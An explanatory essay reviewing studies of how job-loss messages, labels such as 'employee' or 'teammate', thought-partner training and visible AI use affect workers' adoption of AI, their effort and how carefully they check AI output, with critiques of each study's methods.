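Bad news about jobs seems to have made workers in Japan more willing to use AI. *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements study, reports a survey of full-time employees in Japan and the United States in May and June 2024. One randomly chosen group was told that AI could replace 14 percent of current jobs, and another that it could replace 47 percent. After exclusions, the sample was 1,726 people in Japan and 2,399 in the United States.

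In Japan, 75 percent of the group given the higher figure said they wanted to use generative AI at work, compared with 70 percent of the group given the lower one. In the United States, the share was 63 percent in both groups.

The paper's main estimate for Japan sounds much larger, but it is roughly the same five-point difference between the groups, expressed per point of change in people's forecasts. Willingness to use AI rose by 4.9 points for each additional percentage point of jobs that people expected it to replace within a year. The two messages differed by 33 points, but the paper's figures imply that this moved the average one-year forecast by only about 1 point.

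That difference is also less certain than it looks. The study used the messages to isolate the effect of people's beliefs, which is unreliable when the messages barely change those beliefs. By the usual statistical test, the messages changed them too little. The study also counted people as willing to use AI even if they would do so only when required, and it excluded anyone already using AI at work.

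Aoki and colleagues suggest that Japanese workers responded more because fewer of them used AI, so more could still take it up to reduce their risk of being replaced. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, which took part in the study, calls this a "catch-up" effect. Among respondents, 31 percent of the Japanese and 69 percent of the Americans used generative AI privately. Among people in the analysis who did not yet use it at work, 89 percent of Americans and 82 percent of Japanese were already willing to, so there were fewer Americans left to persuade.

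If Japanese workers wanted to protect their jobs, we would also expect them to become keener to learn about AI. The researchers found no clear sign of this, but they had fewer people to study because many had already started learning. Japan and the United States also differ in ways other than AI use, and comparing only two countries can't show which difference matters. For example, Aoki and colleagues cite research finding that industrial robots replaced American workers but increased employment in the Japanese industries that adopted them.

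The American results do not necessarily conflict with those of Merritt and colleagues, because the comparisons were different. Both groups that Aoki and colleagues compared heard that AI would replace jobs, so their experiment could only detect the effect of a larger number. Merritt and colleagues compared managers who heard about job losses with managers who did not.

The two studies also covered different decisions. A worker who fears replacement has a reason to become the person on the team who can use AI, while a manager can protect a team by delaying AI adoption. This could explain why the threat discouraged managers and encouraged some workers, but nobody has tested the same message on both groups.

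The message about 47 percent changed the wording of the original studies, which estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation. Aoki and colleagues changed "exposed" to "replaced" because they thought respondents might find "exposed" ambiguous, and they acknowledge that the new word may make AI sound worse. Since exposure does not imply that anyone loses a job, their experiment partly measures how people react to a common misreading of exposure scores.

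### Employee: who checks the work

Some companies give an AI agent a name, a job title and a manager. According to Kropp, Bedard and colleagues at the BCG Henderson Institute, the consultancy's research arm, leaders hope this will make the technology feel less foreign to staff or show investors and customers that the company is ambitious about AI. Wiles and colleagues, who include Kropp and Bedard, tested how this affects the people who check the agent's work.

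In January 2026 the researchers invited the managers from their survey to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets, and all had 20 minutes. Everyone in the same field received the same documents, but each manager was randomly assigned to be told that the drafter was an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. Of the 857 managers who took part, 813 passed an attention check.

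Across all of these managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The researchers then looked separately at managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart:

| Outcome | No AI on the chart: tool | No AI on the chart: AI employee | AI on the chart: tool | AI on the chart: AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
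| Asked for a second reviewer at a possible cost | 45% | 42% | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility managers took themselves | 62% | 62% | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | 12% | 14% | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score, F1, combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of the manager's corrections that addressed real errors. It fell by about 7 points, or 16 percent, in the last column. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the fall is still about 16 percent in the July 2026 version of the paper. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives 18 percent and does not mention that the result comes from a subgroup. A reader could easily conclude that the label affected managers in general, which the experiment did not find.

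Wiles explained the result to HRD with the example of a spreadsheet. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they started calling it Steve, they might believe that Steve had made the mistake. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager told the researchers colleagues already ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" about an agent called Kevin. Kropp told Fortune that a company cannot fire an AI or hold it accountable, so a person still has to answer for the work.

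### How far to trust the subgroup

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from few people. The subgroup contained about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each story, if the share with AI on the chart was the same among those who finished as in the original survey. Testing several outcomes in several subgroups will also produce some differences by chance. The difference between the two kinds of organisation is fairly clear for accuracy and very clear for second reviews, but for responsibility it is significant only at a looser threshold.

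A comparison is more convincing when researchers plan it in advance. The public part of the study's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three stories and the main outcomes but does not mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers had planned to study this subgroup.

The researchers also could not randomly assign which organisations put AI on their org charts. They found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern, but something they didn't measure could. For example, organisations that put AI on their charts may have had better agents, so their managers had learned to check less.

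Besides the label, the stories differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers had only recently started using the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People might reasonably check a new tool more closely than an established colleague. This explanation is less likely because Alex had also been on the team for six months, and managers did not check his work less carefully. But they may have had other reasons to check it, since the story described him as a recent hire.

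Asking for a second reviewer was sometimes the right choice. The researchers paid managers for asking if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for asking if they had found more. In the subgroup, managers found fewer errors under the employee label, but the label made them about 17 percentage points more likely to choose correctly whether to ask.

The second review could make up for the weaker first one. In the subgroup, managers found about 37 percent of the errors under the tool label and 30 percent under the employee label. If the documents contain 100 errors and a second reviewer finds 37 percent of those the first one missed, the average total is about 49 under both labels, because half the managers ask for a second review under the tool label and 72 percent do under the employee label. The employee label would therefore require 44 percent more second reviews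 to catch about the same number of errors. If it also made second reviewers less careful, so that they found only 30 percent of the remaining errors, the total would drop to about 45.

The employee label did not make managers in either kind of organisation significantly more eager to adopt AI, although encouraging adoption was one of the reasons for using the label. There was little room for an increase, since about 90 percent of managers told about a tool already wanted to adopt it. Kropp and colleagues also list damage to professional identity and trust among the results of their randomised experiment, but in the March 2026 paper the evidence for this is only a correlation from the initial survey.

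### Teammate: a name or a relationship

Calling AI a "teammate" is a softer claim than calling it an "employee", and companies do it for similar reasons. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, the psychologist Harris-Watson says that organisations probably expect the word to improve cooperation, but that research has not yet shown any benefit.

*What's in a Name?* (*Human Factors*, June 2026) tested whether the word "teammate" makes people more willing to accept AI. Its first part surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at least weekly. Those who saw their AI as a teammate attributed more of a mind to it, meaning an ability to plan and to feel. They also accepted it more, for example by finding it more useful or trusting it more.

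In the second and third parts, participants read about a workplace in which the researchers varied the AI's role. One experiment compared "teammate" with "support", and the other compared "teammate" with "tool". Presenting AI as a teammate again led people to attribute more of a mind to it, which was associated with more acceptance. But once the researchers controlled for this attribution of mind, the teammate label was associated with less acceptance on some measures.

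The word may therefore have two opposite effects. Suppose it raises acceptance by 0.3 points because people think the AI can plan, and lowers it by 0.2 points because they find the claim false or irritating. Acceptance then rises by only 0.1 points, and it would fall if the second effect were larger than the first. Researchers can't measure the two effects precisely because they can randomly assign the label but not how much of a mind each person sees in the AI. *What's in a Name?* suggests that a more modest word such as "support" may suit today's systems better.

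People also don't necessarily adopt the description they are given. *Emerging Scholars' Showcase* reports an online experiment in which an AI was randomly introduced as a tool or a teammate, and participants didn't always see it the way it was introduced. Those who saw it as a teammate felt more team spirit. If enthusiastic staff call the AI a teammate, their enthusiasm may have come first, so a manager may gain little by telling the others to call it that too.

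### Training people to use a "thought partner"

Training can do more than simply calling AI a partner, because it can show people what working with a partner involves. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested such training with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft Copilot. One group learned Copilot's features and basic prompts. The other learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" or a smart intern instead of a search engine, and practised refining its answers over several rounds. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company.

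The thought-partner training went with higher quality among the best documents. This is the most encouraging result for the collaborator framing in these experiments, but several problems make it hard to interpret:

- **Time of day.** The control group worked in the morning and the thought-partner group in the afternoon, so anything that differed between the sessions could have affected the results.
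- **Missing documents.** The analysis included only 210 individual documents, and the two groups were not equally likely to produce one. If weaker writers in one group gave up, the remaining documents would look better.
- **Grading.** An AI model graded the documents, and its scores were sensitive to their length.
- **An earlier task.** The afternoon group had first worked in pairs under a strict procedure for using Copilot together. At least 77 people could not connect with their partners, and the procedure went with fewer and worse documents.

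The training also combined a new description of AI with practice in using it, so even a perfect version of the experiment could not show that the words "thought partner" made the difference. A company that only wants better documents may not care which part works, but the experiment does not show that it could skip the practice and change only the description. Farach and colleagues work for Microsoft, although they report these problems themselves.

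### Authorship: effort after AI has done the creative part

Telling people who made something can affect how much they want to add to it. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work, task meaning and effort decline* describes an experiment that Nikolova and colleagues ran in the same form with 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants saw three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half were told that a marketing professional had written them, and half that AI marketing software had. After rating the slogans, participants could suggest one of their own.

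The AI label lowered how meaningful people found the task by only 0.07 standard deviations, but it had a larger effect on effort. About 26 percent of participants offered a slogan, and the label reduced this share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13 percent. People also rated the same slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they thought AI had written them.

The AI label made people less keen to offer a better slogan, although a low opinion of the original might be expected to make them keener. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that people lose motivation when they think AI has already done the creative part. But the fall in meaning is so small that it may explain only part of the fall in effort. The experiment also had no group that saw the slogans without a stated author, so it can't show whether the AI label discouraged people or the thought of working alongside a professional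 encouraged them.

A loss of motivation would weaken the focus mechanism in Gans and Goldfarb's model, which assumes that people put the time AI saves into the tasks that remain. An editor who receives an AI's draft might see less point in improving it. But the participants were members of the public doing an optional extra task, and they didn't work with an AI. An editor has a salary, a deadline and a reputation to protect, so the effect at work could be smaller. It could also build up if most of what an editor sees carries the same label.

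### Being seen to use AI

People also think about how using AI reflects on them. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether this changes how they work. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to identify objects in 50 blurred pictures. For each picture, they chose one of 16 categories, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then switch to the AI's answer if it differed from their own. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

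A human resources specialist then rated the freelancers, and about 30 percent of them would be invited back at double the pay. Almog randomly varied what the specialist could see about each freelancer, and told the freelancers what that was. For a third of them, the specialist saw only how often their final answers were right. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

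| Measure | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures on which the freelancer switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Right answers before seeing the AI's recommendation | 55.3% | 56.1% (could be chance) |
| Right answers at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Freelancers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Freelancers used the AI less when someone could see them using it, and made more mistakes as a result. They did not become better at spotting the AI's errors. Their accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in Almog's simulation, which randomly cancelled some of the control group's switches to the AI's answers.

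The freelancers had good reason to ignore the impression they made, because Almog told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be in another session of the same task with the same AI. He also told some of them that the specialist already knew about their good record on the platform. This reassurance made no difference, and some freelancers said it had raised expectations that they tried to meet by using less AI.

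They seem to have worried mainly about appearing unsure of themselves. At the end of the job, Almog let them choose one quality for him to praise in public feedback on their profiles. Confidence in their own judgement was the choice of 12 percent of those told the feedback would not reveal how much they had used AI, and 26 percent of those who expected it to. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups.

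The freelancers' fear was reasonable, judging by how they rated each other. Almog asked returning freelancers to rate 20 real profiles, and paid them partly according to how accurate a matched colleague was in the second job. They still marked people down for using AI, and three additional switches to the AI's answer lowered a colleague's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. The second job came with the same AI. The penalty might have made sense for a job without AI, where unaided skill matters more.

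Almog cites similar findings from professional and office work. In a 2025 experiment by Haiyang Yang and colleagues, physicians read descriptions of other physicians and judged those who relied on generative AI to have weaker clinical skills. Reif, Larrick and Soll found experimental evidence that people penalise colleagues for using AI at work. These results fit the stigma that many professionals described to Anthropic Interviewer.

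The penalty gives people a reason to hide their AI use. Ling, Kale and Imas found that people under-reported it even in a university survey, where little was at stake. Surveys may therefore underestimate how much professionals use AI. Hiding it also makes it harder for colleagues to learn from each other or know which parts of a document need checking.

When employers ask staff to disclose their use of AI, this can help reviewers, but it may also lead staff to ignore good advice. In Almog's experiment, the AI alone was right 85 percent of the time, so people would have done better on average by accepting every recommendation. If an AI is often wrong and people accept its answers too readily, the same reluctance to follow its advice could improve their work. Visible use might also carry no penalty at a company that openly rewards it. Almog's freelancers did a simple task for an unknown employer,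 and he notes that heavy AI use could in principle make people look adaptable.

### After the first impression

Most of these experiments lasted less than a day, so they measured how people reacted to a description before they had used the AI much. The five-week study *Out of sync* (2026) suggests that early reactions can be misleading. Student teams worked with either a "supportive" or a "cognitive" AI agent. Teams with the supportive agent rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher later.

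Students with the supportive agent also used more words such as "teammate" when they reflected on the project, but they rated the agent as less helpful. The estimate is imprecise, and counting words is a rough way to measure what people think. The agents themselves also differed, rather than just their descriptions. Still, the result gives companies a reason not to treat friendly language as a sign that their AI is useful.

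In a workplace, an AI agent may act as a teammate as well as be called one. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that several teams at a large technology company shared and that could act without being asked. Its arrival disrupted unwritten rules about how people worked together. Staff had to negotiate what kind of relationship to have with it, how far to trust it and which decisions to keep for themselves. Calling the agent a tool would not have settled these questions, because it would still have acted on its own among several people. The study was qualitative and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the word "teammate" mattered.

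Descriptions of AI have changed what managers say they intend to do, how carefully some of them check its work, how much effort people volunteer and how openly they rely on its advice. No experiment here followed people long enough to show whether a description changes how much they use AI months later. In Microsoft's experiment, employers clearly influenced how much people used Copilot, but their choice of words may be a small part of that influence. A company could test the effect of wording by introducing the same agent to randomly chosen teams as a tool and to the others as a teammate, then comparing the teams' use and errors a year later.
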